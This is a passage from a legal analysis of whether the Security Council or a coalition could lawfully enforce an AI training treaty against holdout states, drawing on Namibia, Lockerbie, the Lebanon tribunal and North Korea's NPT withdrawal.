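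The drafts therefore rest on self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take these words literally, but others accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, as do several governments, including the American and British. Britain also considers whether the state will have another chance to stop the attack. The British approach is probably the most useful for MIRI, because a training run might be the last chance to intervene.

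Even so, the argument requires an expected attack. The holdout in MIRI's scenario is training a model on its own territory and may intend no harm. The danger is that it will lose control of the model. The argument would be stronger if the holdout planned to use the model to disable its rivals' defences, but the drafts do not require evidence of such a plan.

The leading international authorities favour taking cases like this to the Security Council. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted that states may use force against imminent attacks, but said they should take more distant threats to the Council. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held in Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda that Article 51 does not allow states to use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the limits it sets.

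State practice is less tidy. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Council unanimously condemned it. When Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, the Council did nothing. Scher and colleagues cite three other cases:

- The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, but neither has officially acknowledged this, so neither has defended its legality.
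- In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. They claimed authority from earlier Council resolutions, a reading that Russia and China rejected.
- After joining Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran, the United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, and many governments disagreed.

These cases show that powerful states sometimes attack a programme they fear and suffer few consequences. The cases do not establish a right to attack, and the attackers did not rely on a treaty among themselves for permission.

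The milder non-party measures are on much firmer ground:

| Measure against a non-party | Legal position without the Council |
|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips or equipment | Generally lawful, since states have no general duty to trade; trade agreements may require a security or other exception |
| Banning imports of AI services; refusing visas | Much the same |
| Freezing the government's assets | Doubtful, because the holdout has broken no obligation that the freeze could answer |
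| Sabotaging data centres by cyberattack | Probably unlawful, and a use of force if it causes serious physical damage |
| Bombing data centres | Unlawful unless self-defence applies |

### The reply about the scale of the danger

MIRI answers that ordinary rules were not written for a threat of this size. The annotated treaty's commentary compares any outsider's creation of a single superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be intolerable, and that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary to survive. They prefer to write the threat of force into the text, where it can deter a holdout and be limited, rather than leave it unspoken.

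MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its coalition to the wartime alliance against Nazi Germany. It argues that some companies or governments may want superintelligence so badly that no threat of punishment will deter them, so the coalition must make it physically impossible for them to succeed.

If governments came to believe this, they might well attack regardless of the law, and many people would think them right. But a government that does not share MIRI's estimate would see foreign aircraft bombing a lawful business. The size of the danger would not legally excuse the attack either. A state can sometimes plead necessity for breaking an international obligation, but not for breaking a peremptory norm.

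The scale of the danger is a better reason to seek the Council's authority than to act without it. The November agreement assumes that the United States and China lead the coalition together, so only Britain, France or Russia would be left to veto a resolution against a holdout. If one of them vetoed it, the drafts would still let a party act alone, but that party would be relying on its own claim of self-defence.

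## Whether the Council may impose lasting rules on states that refused them

A treaty among some states cannot authorise an attack on a holdout, so the Security Council would have to authorise any lawful use of force to compel it. The holdout could then argue that the Council lacks the power to bind it. That argument would be weak against an order addressed to the holdout alone, even a permanent one, but stronger against a rule that covered every state and did not respond to a particular crisis.

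### Lasting orders to one state

South Africa had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate since the First World War. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In resolution 276 (1970) the Council declared its presence illegal, and later that year it asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences this had for other states.

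Some governments maintained that Article 25, the duty to carry out Council decisions, covered only enforcement under Chapter VII. The International Court of Justice disagreed in its June 1971 opinion on Namibia. It reasoned that Article 25 stands outside Chapter VII and would be redundant if it covered only enforcement measures, which Article 48 already makes compulsory. The Court held that the duty also bound members that had voted against a decision and members without a seat on the Council. The judges advised by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to leave Namibia, and by 11 to 4 that other members had to avoid dealings that implied its presence was lawful.

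Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice, dissenting, thought the Council could not abolish or alter territorial rights, even under Chapter VII. Wood and Sthoeger, in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, read the majority as accepting that the Council can make permanent decisions about who may lawfully administer a territory. They note that only Article 40, on provisional measures, hints at a time limit.

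The Council went further after the Gulf War of 1991. A UN commission marked out the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and Iraq protested that only the two states could agree a boundary. The Council declared the commission's line final in 1993, and Iraq accepted it the following year. Some lawyers still consider the decision unlawful, and the Council called the commission's work a "technical exercise", which suggests some unease. But no state challenged the decision's legality. A permanent order requiring one named holdout to stay below a training cap would therefore have respectable precedents.

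In the Lockerbie case, the Court put Libya's duty to obey the Council above its rights under the Montreal Convention, but the case is a weaker precedent than lawyers often suggest. The Council issued its order on 31 March 1992, three days after the hearings ended. On 14 April the Court refused, by 11 votes to 5, to protect Libya's claimed right to try the suspects itself. It found only that the duty to obey applied "prima facie" to the new resolution and expressly left the resolution's definitive legal effect for later. In 1998 it ruled, over British and American objections, that it could hear the case. The parties dropped the case in 2003, so the Court never decided whether the resolution was valid.

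A valid Council decision prevails over a treaty, but the case did not settle who, if anyone, can declare a decision invalid. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, conclude that states must treat a resolution as valid unless a case reaches the Court and the judges are willing to rule on it. A holdout that thought the Council had exceeded its powers would have no reliable way to get a ruling.

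### Whether a threat must be specific

A separate objection is that the Council exceeds its powers when it lays down general duties with no end date. The British lawyer Matthew Happold argued this in a 2003 article on resolution 1373. In his view, the Charter gives each UN organ its own role, and the Council's is essentially to react to particular dangers by identifying them and taking measures to end them. He argued that it is for states to make general rules by negotiating treaties, often through the General Assembly.

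In *Non-proliferation Law and the United Nations System*, Daniel Joyner (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons on different grounds. He points to Article 26 of the Charter, which makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to the UN's members. Article 11 lets the General Assembly recommend principles on the same subject. Joyner argues that in resolution 1540 the Council used its enforcement powers to take over a task it was supposed to share.

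Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, defends general resolutions. He argues that the Council must be able to deal with abstract threats as well as specific ones, provided its measures are genuinely linked to maintaining peace. If terrorism as such is a threat, the Council need not wait for each new group to form before acting.

The wording of Article 39 favours Talmon, because it refers to "any threat to the peace" without mentioning a particular state or dispute. Wood and Sthoeger add in *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* that breaches of the peace and acts of aggression are likely to be specific events, but threats need not be. One of them had written in the 1990s that the Council "does not lay down new rules of general application". They now explain that this described the Council's practice at the time, not its legal limits.

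Happold's side can reply that the surrounding articles were written with a particular crisis in mind. Article 40 refers to preventing "an aggravation of the situation" and to "the parties concerned". This wording suggests what the drafters expected, but Article 40 covers only provisional measures, and the drafters could have expected the Council to deal with particular crises without prohibiting it from imposing lasting rules.

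Joyner's argument is harder to answer. If the Council could regulate weapons for all states whenever it called their spread a threat, it would seldom need to submit plans to anyone under Article 26. A defender can say that Article 26 is for ordinary times and Chapter VII for dangerous ones, but then much depends on whether the Council is honest when it finds a threat. Joyner's argument would apply most directly to a ban on autonomous weapons. It would be weaker against a cap on civilian AI training runs, which are not armaments, although Happold's objection would apply to both.

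### What states have accepted since 2004

Under the Vienna Convention, states' later conduct under a treaty can guide its interpretation if it shows that the parties agree on its meaning. Between 2014 and 2019 the Council adopted several other general resolutions on terrorism. More than 100 states supported resolution 2178 on foreign fighters. Sixty-six sponsored resolution 2396 (2017), which requires states to collect airline passenger data and biometric records, and 69 sponsored resolution 2462 (2019) on terrorist financing.

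Musmeci finds that in the debates on these texts, no government questioned the Council's right to legislate. Egypt, for instance, complained in 2017 about new and costly obligations but not about the Council's powers. Musmeci shares Happold's original objection but concludes that states have since accepted a wider reading of Article 41, though only for terrorism. He points to resolution 1540, which dealt with weapons and drew much louder legal objections.

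Wood and Sthoeger conclude more broadly that the concerns about resolution 1540 were mostly about whether the Council should act in this way, and that nearly all states are trying to comply. The first claim understates the legal objections that Indonesia, Iran and Algeria raised in 2004, though none of the three has refused to comply on those grounds.

Musmeci suggests that governments welcomed the terrorism resolutions partly because they left "terrorism" vague enough to use against domestic opponents. Those resolutions increased governments' power over people in their territory, whereas a ceiling on AI training would reduce governments' own freedom. We can therefore infer little from their acceptance of the resolutions about how they would receive a ceiling.

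The Council has had more trouble with other subjects. In resolution 1422 (2002), it asked the International Criminal Court not to pursue peacekeepers from states outside the court's treaty. About twenty delegations criticised the plan. The Council renewed the arrangement once, and it lapsed in 2004 after the United States gave up seeking a second renewal. In April 2024, Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, although 13 members voted for it.

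Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, cites both episodes and argues that great-power rivalry has made any growth of the Council's legislative role impossible. He denies that the Council has such a role, but still considers the existing resolutions binding because, in his view, the Council misused a power it had rather than claiming one it lacked. By the same reasoning, a state that refused an AI agreement would have to obey a Council resolution imposing lasting rules on it, even if the resolution were improper.

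The Council's power to pass general rules on terrorism now looks secure. Its power to do so on weapons of mass destruction is probably secure too, since resolution 1540 has stood for over twenty years. Whether the power extends to a new subject such as AI is still an open question.

### The Special Tribunal for Lebanon

The clearest case of the Council bringing an unratified agreement into force is the agreement between the UN and Lebanon on a tribunal to try those responsible for killing Rafik Hariri. Hariri, a former prime minister, and more than twenty other people were killed by a bomb in Beirut on 14 February 2005. The Council asked the UN Secretary-General to negotiate the agreement with Lebanon, and both sides had signed it by February 2007.

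Lebanon could not ratify the tribunal agreement. The speaker of parliament, Nabih Berri, who opposed the government, would not convene a session. President Émile Lahoud regarded the cabinet as illegitimate because its Shia ministers had resigned. In May, Prime Minister Fouad Siniora told the UN that most members of parliament supported the tribunal but had no means of approving it, and he asked the Council for a binding decision.

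The Council adopted resolution 1757 on 30 May 2007. Acting under Chapter VII, it decided that the provisions of the agreement annexed to the resolution would take effect on 10 June unless Lebanon completed ratification first. Ten members voted in favour. China, Indonesia, Qatar, Russia and South Africa abstained.

None of the five opposed a trial. Russia's delegate argued that one party to a two-party treaty could not bring it into force alone. China warned that the Council was overriding Lebanon's legislature and setting a precedent for interference in domestic affairs. The other three raised similar concerns about Lebanon's sovereignty and constitution.

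In 2012 lawyers for the accused made many of the same arguments to the tribunal itself, and the trial judges rejected them that July. They held that the resolution alone had created the tribunal, by incorporating the annexed text, so it did not matter that Lebanon had never ratified the agreement. They also noted that Lebanon had cooperated with the tribunal and helped pay for it. The appeals judges agreed in October. Most of them also held that they had no power to review the Council's decision. The tribunal's president, David Baragwanath, thought they did, but he too considered the tribunal lawful.

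International judges have never agreed on whether courts may review the Council's decisions to act under Chapter VII. In 1995 the appeals judges of the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined the legality of their own court's creation and upheld it. Two years later judges at the Rwanda tribunal said that the Council's decision to act under Chapter VII was not a matter for courts.

Under the Lebanon judges' reasoning, the Council could annex the text of an unratified AI agreement to a resolution and give its provisions legal force. A state that had refused the agreement would still not become a party to it. That state would have no vote in the treaty's assembly, and it could withdraw only if the Council had copied the withdrawal clause and meant it to apply.

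The facts of the case are less encouraging. Lebanon's government had negotiated the agreement and asked for the order, whereas a state holding out against an AI treaty would have rejected the text. This difference doesn't matter legally if the order draws its force from Chapter VII, but it matters a great deal politically. Russia and China abstained even though Lebanon's cabinet had requested the order, and they might well have vetoed it if the cabinet had been opposed. Resolution 1757 also dealt with only one country and one series of attacks. To annex an AI treaty to a resolution and bind all states to it, the Council would also need the power to legislate, which is disputed.

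The terrorist-financing treaty behind resolution 1373 is a closer model for rules that bind all states. By Musmeci's count, only four states were parties when the Council adopted the resolution, and 188 are now. Some would have joined anyway, but many governments were evidently willing to formally accept duties that already bound them.

The tribunal also had trouble enforcing its orders. Prosecutors linked the accused to Hezbollah, an armed movement that refused to cooperate, and the Lebanese authorities arrested none of them. The judges convicted three men in their absence, and the tribunal closed at the end of 2023. An AI inspectorate created in this way would also need the holdout state's police, or at least its permission, to enter a data centre.

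### AI as a threat to the peace

Before imposing any of this, the Council would have to find a threat to the peace under Article 39. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) describes the implications of AI for such findings as underdeveloped. It mostly covers AI used in conflict, such as automated targeting and cyberattacks, where responsibility is hard to establish. With a very large training run, the developer is usually known, and the difficulty is that the harm has not happened and may never.

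The Charter does not require the Council to wait for harm. The Council acted against Iran in 2006 because of proliferation risks, long before Iran could have built a bomb. A threat also does not have to involve weapons or hostile intent. In September 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace. In July 2020, however, when COVID-19 had killed about half a million people, it said only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, which is the milder language of Chapter VI. A dispute between the United States and China over the World Health Organization had delayed the resolution for months.

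Climate change may be the closest political parallel, because emissions come mainly from lawful businesses and the damage is spread over many countries and years. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft that would have made climate risks a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict, even though the draft would not have required states to cut emissions. Twelve members supported it, India voted against and China abstained.

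How strong a finding on AI would be depends on the facts:

| Facts before the Council | Nearest precedent | Basis for finding a threat |
|---|---|---|
| A government trains a model to disable other states' defences | Iran's nuclear programme, 2006 | Strong, if the evidence of purpose is good |
| A company trains a model that it may be unable to control | Ebola, 2014 | Arguable; depends on agreed technical evidence |
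| A state refuses inspectors whom it is legally bound to admit | Iraq, 2002 | Fairly strong, if it may be hiding something dangerous |
| A non-party refuses inspectors whom it never agreed to admit | Libya, 1992 | Weak without other evidence of danger |
| A non-party trains above the cap, with no sign of unusual danger | None | Very weak |

The Libyan precedent shows how the Council might strengthen its case against a non-party. In January 1992 it urged Libya to respond to the requests over Lockerbie, without ordering it to. In March it found that Libya's failure to respond, and to show that it had renounced terrorism, was itself a threat to the peace. The Council could ask a state that refused an AI agreement to admit inspectors, and then treat a refusal as part of the threat. But the request to Libya followed the bombing of an airliner that had killed 270 people, and a refusal to open a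 data centre where nothing had yet gone wrong would look much less alarming.

The second row of the table matters most to people who fear losing control of AI. Ebola is a helpful precedent because the outbreak threatened other countries without anyone intending it. But doctors could count the dead and trace the infection across borders. A finding about a model still in training would rest on forecasts, and the holdout could probably produce its own experts to dispute them. The NYU Center on International Cooperation notes that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks, so it would have difficulty deciding which experts to believe.

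Talmon's requirement of a genuine link would also limit what the Council could do after finding a threat. A ban on one dangerous training run would easily satisfy it. But a worldwide cap low enough to block thousands of harmless runs would be harder to justify, unless experts could show that nobody can tell in advance which runs are dangerous.

If the Council found a threat, a court would be unlikely to overturn that finding, since judges have allowed the Council very wide discretion. States can check the Council more effectively by disobeying it. Wood and Sthoeger warn that states may stop complying if the Council seems to legislate routinely or without good reason. In 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop enforcing the sanctions on Libya unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a third country. The two governments accepted a Scottish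 court sitting in the Netherlands, and Libya handed over the suspects the next year.

### Taiwan and other non-members

In the Namibia opinion the Court said that the Charter did not oblige non-members to obey the Council, but that they could not treat South Africa's presence in Namibia as lawful, because its illegality could be invoked against any state. This reasoning would not help much with AI, because it concerned the legal status of a territory, and a non-member that trained a large model would not be relying on anything the Council had declared void. Article 2(6) requires the UN to ensure that non-members respect the Charter's principles as far as peace requires, but lawyers disagree about whether it can impose duties on them.

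Few non-members of the UN have much computing power, but Taiwan, with its chip factories, is the important exception. In 1971 the General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as the only lawful representative of China at the UN and expelled the delegates of the government in Taipei. If Taiwan is part of China, as Beijing holds, a Council decision formally applies to it, but China, the member responsible for compliance, does not control the factories. If Taiwan is a separate state, it is a non-member, and its duty to obey is uncertain.

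Taiwan has mostly avoided the problem by complying voluntarily. It banned trade with North Korea in September 2017, after the Council tightened sanctions, and its law on terrorist financing allows it to freeze the assets of people on UN lists. It would also have strong reasons to comply with an AI resolution that its main customers supported. The Council could also influence Taiwan's factories indirectly, by ordering the Netherlands and other members to control the equipment they supply.

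The resolution would have to be worded carefully, because China could veto any text that treated Taiwan as a state. Some fisheries agreements avoid the issue by admitting Taiwan as a "fishing entity". A similar phrase might work in an AI resolution, though China would have more reason to resist it for chips than for fishing.

### Courts that refuse to apply Council measures

A Council decision can be binding internationally and still fail in a member's own courts. In 2001 the Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets. Kadi had seen no evidence against him and could not appeal the listing to any court.

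Kadi first lost in 2005, when a lower EU court held that it could review the measure only against peremptory norms. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because the EU had denied him a hearing and effective judicial review and had unjustifiably restricted his property rights. It gave the EU three months to correct these faults. The EU listed him again, and its courts ruled against the new listing in 2010 and, on appeal, in 2013, by which time the UN committee had removed his name.

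The European judges said that their ruling, which reviewed an EU regulation against EU law, did not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law. Wood and Sthoeger therefore see no legal excuse for disobeying the Council in the Kadi case, and under international law they are probably right. But a member whose courts annul its sanctions laws cannot carry out the sanctions, even if it is still obliged to. Pressure from such cases helped persuade the Council to appoint an ombudsperson in 2009, who reviews requests for removal from the al-Qaida list.

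In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court quashed British asset-freezing orders because Parliament had not clearly authorised ministers to restrict basic rights in this way. Parliament passed emergency legislation within weeks. For an AI regime, a general cap enacted by parliaments and applied to every developer would therefore be easier to defend in court than a UN list of banned companies or researchers. If the Council did want such a list, it would need to give those listed its reasons and a fair way to challenge their listing.

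National legislatures can be a greater obstacle than courts. In 1971 the US Congress passed a law that allowed imports of chrome from Southern Rhodesia, despite binding Council sanctions that the United States had voted for. A federal appeals court accepted in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) that this violated the country's obligations under the Charter, but held that Congress had the constitutional power to do it. The imports continued until Congress changed the law in 1977. Congress could likewise exempt American developers from a Council cap on training, even if the president's delegate had supported it.

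## What the Council did about states outside the NPT

The Security Council probably has the power to order a UN member to observe a treaty that the member has left or never joined. It has used that power once for the NPT, against North Korea in 2006. Israel, India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and the Council only asked them to accept safeguards or to join.

### North Korea's first notice of withdrawal

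North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. The Soviet Union had apparently made membership a condition for supplying two reactors, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*. North Korea had eighteen months under the treaty to bring a safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force, but took more than six years.

Inspections began in May 1992. The plutonium and nuclear waste North Korea had declared did not match the inspectors' samples, which suggested it had more plutonium than it admitted. The inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA invoked a special inspection procedure in the safeguards agreement, and North Korea refused again, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

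On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was withdrawing from the NPT. It cited Team Spirit, an American and South Korean military exercise, and what it called the inspectors' lack of impartiality. On 1 April, while North Korea was still a party to the NPT, the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Council.

The Council responded on 11 May with resolution 825, which "calls upon" North Korea to reconsider its announcement, honour its obligations under the treaty and comply with its safeguards agreement. The resolution does not mention Chapter VII and did not oblige North Korea to stay in the treaty. Even so, China and Pakistan abstained, while the other thirteen members voted in favour (UN Security Council, *Resolution S/RES/825(1993)*, 1993).

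On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea agreed in talks with the United States to suspend it. Western governments took this to mean that North Korea was still a full party to the NPT, but North Korea claimed a special status. It allowed inspectors to do only limited work, and it argued in a letter circulated to the UN Security Council (1994) that its safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993.

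The dispute nearly led to war in 1994. That May, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made earlier. It left the IAEA in June, while the United States was considering military action. Former President Jimmy Carter then visited Pyongyang, and the two governments reached the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze until late 2002, but they could never verify North Korea's original declaration.

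### One day's notice in 2003

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea later denied making the admission. The consortium supplying the fuel oil suspended deliveries, and in December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and told the inspectors to leave.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. In its letter to the other parties, it complained that President Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and was planning a pre-emptive strike. It also said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

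The IAEA's board referred the case to the Council on 12 February by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. American officials had assured worried governments that they would not ask for sanctions, at least not immediately. A week later the Council passed the matter to a group of experts. On 8 April the five permanent members discussed an American-led proposal for a public statement criticising North Korea. China blocked it with strong Russian support, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis as Pyongyang Vows To Avoid* (2003). The full Council met in private the next day, just under three months after the announcement, and its president told reporters afterwards that members had "expressed their concern".

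China and Russia wanted the United States to negotiate directly with North Korea and thought that pressure from the Council would get in the way. American and British forces had invaded Iraq three weeks earlier, which had divided the Council and further alarmed North Korea. North Korea's foreign ministry said that Council involvement was a prelude to war and that it would not recognise any resolution. Pakistan's seat on the Council was another difficulty, according to du Preez and Potter's April 2003 analysis, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. Pakistan was a severe critic of the treaty, and some reports linked it to North Korea's uranium programme.

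### Whether and when North Korea left

North Korea considered itself out of the NPT as of 11 January 2003. Du Preez and Potter reported a "generally held view" that it would leave on 10 April, three months after it announced its withdrawal. According to VOA News' *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003), Japan accepted neither date and considered North Korea still bound because it had not followed the proper procedure.

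The January date is the hardest to defend. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but neither the Convention nor the NPT provides for suspending a notice and resuming it ten years later. If this were allowed, any party could give notice, suspend it on the last day, and then leave overnight whenever it liked, without giving the other parties useful warning. An AI treaty could prevent this by stating that a suspended notice lapses.

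North Korea may have left the NPT even if its notice was faulty. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that Article X words the three months' notice as a promise, not a condition of leaving. North Korea might therefore have left at once and owed reparation to any state harmed by the missing notice. Alternatively, its withdrawal might have taken effect only after three months. Kirgis thought the law did not clearly settle which.

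Bunn and Timerbaev also dispute North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. Since North Korea gave no new three-month notice, they argue, it had to rely on the reasons in its 1993 notice, which were weak. The United States and South Korea had held many military exercises like the one cited in that notice. These did not involve nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. But if the January 2003 letter counts as a new notice, its reasons count too, and fear of a pre-emptive American attack is closer to the subject of the treaty than the 1993 complaint about biased inspectors.

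North Korea could probably have left the treaty even if its reasons were weak, since Article X leaves the decision to the withdrawing state. The Council has never tried to judge whether a state made that decision in good faith.

April 2003 therefore seems the best answer. It gives the other parties the three months' notice that Article X requires, and it does not let them keep a state in the treaty by refusing to acknowledge that it has left.

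Whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was effective mattered for inspections and for the legality of its first nuclear test. Article 26 of its safeguards agreement keeps the agreement in force only while North Korea is a party to the NPT. If North Korea left in 2003, the IAEA lost its treaty right to inspect, and the October 2006 test did not violate the NPT. A committee of the New York County Lawyers' Association found that the test violated no international obligation then in force, which can be correct only if the withdrawal was effective. On Japan's view, the test clearly breached the treaty.

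No institution has ruled on whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT. The IAEA says it cannot decide who belongs to the treaty because it is not a party itself. The treaty's parties, its three depositary governments and the Council never issued an agreed statement. At the 2005 review conference, the chair set North Korea's nameplate aside. A list of parties that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprinted in 2026 still includes North Korea, with a footnote about its withdrawal announcement. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives the number of parties as "190 (191 with North Korea*)".

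Some leaders and officials have referred to North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, though others have avoided the subject. At a Non-Aligned Movement summit in February 2003, leaders of NPT states "noted the withdrawal" after North Korea reportedly persuaded them to drop an appeal to reverse it. Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, writes that North Korea "completed its withdrawal".

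The International Peace Institute suggests several reasons why governments prefer to leave open whether North Korea has withdrawn from the NPT. If North Korea came back, there would be no official precedent of a state leaving. Governments that recognised the withdrawal would have to choose between tolerating it and punishing North Korea for using a right that Article X gives it. They would also be acknowledging a new kind of nuclear power, one that had promised not to build nuclear weapons, then left the treaty and built them.

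### What the Council ordered in resolution 1718

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718 five days later. In *The Adoption of United Nations Security Council Resolution 1718*, the American ambassador, Bolton (2006), called the test one of the gravest threats the Council had ever faced. The Council acted under Chapter VII and cited Article 41, which covers measures short of force. China and Russia had insisted on citing Article 41 so that nobody could read the resolution as permission to attack.

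The resolution deals with the NPT in two ways. The Council "demands" that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and "return to" the treaty and to IAEA safeguards. Only North Korea could do either of those things. The Council also "decides" what North Korea must do in the meantime, and the wording of that paragraph is in the UN Security Council's *Full text of United Nations Security Council measure 1718*:

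- North Korea "shall abandon all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes" completely, verifiably and irreversibly.
- It "shall act strictly in accordance with the obligations applicable to parties" under the NPT.
- It must also follow "the terms and conditions" of its safeguards agreement, and give the IAEA whatever further access to people, documents and sites the agency considers necessary.

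In resolution 825, the Council had asked North Korea to honour its own obligations under the treaty. The same words in 2006 would have meant little if North Korea had validly left, since it would have had no such obligations. The phrase "obligations applicable to parties" avoids this problem. The Council required North Korea, as a UN member, to follow the NPT's rules, so the order binds it whether it left the treaty in January 2003, in April 2003 or not at all. It must also follow the terms of its safeguards agreement, even if that agreement has lapsed.

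The Council imposed the duties of NPT membership on North Korea without the corresponding rights. Parties to the treaty may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but North Korea had to give up all its existing nuclear programmes. A party can withdraw on three months' notice, but North Korea is bound until the Council ends the order, and any permanent member can veto that. The order's preamble restates that North Korea cannot be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so it has the duties of a state that has renounced nuclear weapons.

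Commentators sometimes overlook this second source of obligation. Joyner (2012) gives North Korea the same legal status as Israel, India and Pakistan, whose nuclear programmes, he writes, other states and the IAEA cannot substantively question in law. That may be true of North Korea under the NPT, but it has not been true under the Charter since October 2006. Mishra (2020), in *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold*, places North Korea in a "legal grey area". Its membership of the treaty is uncertain, but it clearly has a duty under the Charter to give up the weapons.

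North Korea's ambassador told the Council that his government totally rejected the resolution, and walked out of the meeting.

### Six tests and the end of the expert panel

North Korea tested five more devices. Each test after 2006 broke a binding order, and the Council unanimously tightened its sanctions every time:

| Test | Council response | Days later | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
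| 9 October 2006 | Resolution 1718 | 5 | Order to disarm; bans on supplying major weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries |
| 25 May 2009 | Resolution 1874 | 18 | Ban on all North Korean arms exports; a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
| 12 February 2013 | Resolution 2094 | 23 | Compulsory inspection of suspicious cargo; tighter financial controls |
| 6 January 2016 | Resolution 2270 | 56 | Inspection of all cargo to and from North Korea; limits on its coal and iron exports |
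| 9 September 2016 | Resolution 2321 | 82 | An annual cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | Resolution 2375 | 8 | Ban on textile exports; a cap on refined oil imports |

After North Korea's missile tests in 2017, the Council also adopted resolutions that banned its coal exports and further lowered the cap on its oil imports. These measures bound North Korea's trading partners, and for a time they reduced its trade. China, which accounted for almost all of that trade, reported that its imports from North Korea fell by nearly nine-tenths in 2018. North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since September 2017, but it has not given up its weapons.

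North Korea's periods of real restraint came from bargains. It produced no plutonium at Yongbyon while the Agreed Framework was in force. In 2007, some months after resolution 1718, it shut the site down in return for fuel oil and access to its money in a Macau bank, which had frozen the accounts under American pressure. IAEA inspectors returned that July. The Council's sanctions and China's displeasure may have helped to bring North Korea back to the talks, but the 2007 deal gave it things the Council had not offered. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009, days after the Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested its second nuclear device in May.

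The order might have been easier to enforce if North Korea had depended on foreign nuclear suppliers. The Soviet Union had provided a research reactor and training early on, but North Korea mined its own uranium and designed the Yongbyon reactor that made its plutonium. The International Peace Institute concludes that requiring a departing state to return imported equipment is effective only to the extent that the state depends on imports. But Kile writes in *Nuclear arms control and non-proliferation* that the 2006 test used technology and material imported for peaceful purposes.

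The permanent members stopped agreeing on North Korea after 2017. In May 2022, after a series of North Korean missile launches, thirteen members voted for an American draft that would have tightened the sanctions, but China and Russia vetoed it. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, which had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia for use in Ukraine. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, and that October eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team.

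Russia's veto ended the panel but left resolution 1718 and the sanctions legally in force. Russia could stop helping to enforce them, even though it could not repeal them alone. Later in 2024 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called North Korean denuclearisation a "closed issue".

In May 2026, during an NPT review conference in New York, North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, said that his country would not be bound by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever". The South China Morning Post's *North Korea says nuclear status 'will not change' despite external pressure* reported the statement and said that North Korea is believed to have dozens of warheads. Kim also said that the country's status as a nuclear-armed state is now "enshrined in the constitution" (Euronews, 2026). Even if he was right that the NPT does not bind North Korea, Security Council resolution 1718 still does.

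### What the Council asked of Israel

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards at the site. Israel had not joined the treaty and had no agreement to let inspectors into Dimona, the reactor where it was widely thought to have made plutonium for weapons.

The Council unanimously adopted resolution 487 on 19 June. Most of the text condemns the attack, but one paragraph "calls upon Israel urgently to place its nuclear facilities" under IAEA safeguards. The Council did not ask Israel to join the NPT or to give up any weapons. It did not cite Chapter VII, and the preamble described the air raid, not Israel's nuclear programme, as the danger to peace.

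The paragraph on safeguards is almost certainly a recommendation. "Calls upon" can sometimes be binding, but the context here suggests that it isn't. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had negotiated the text with Iraq's foreign minister so that it contained no sanctions, and it set out no follow-up if Israel refused.

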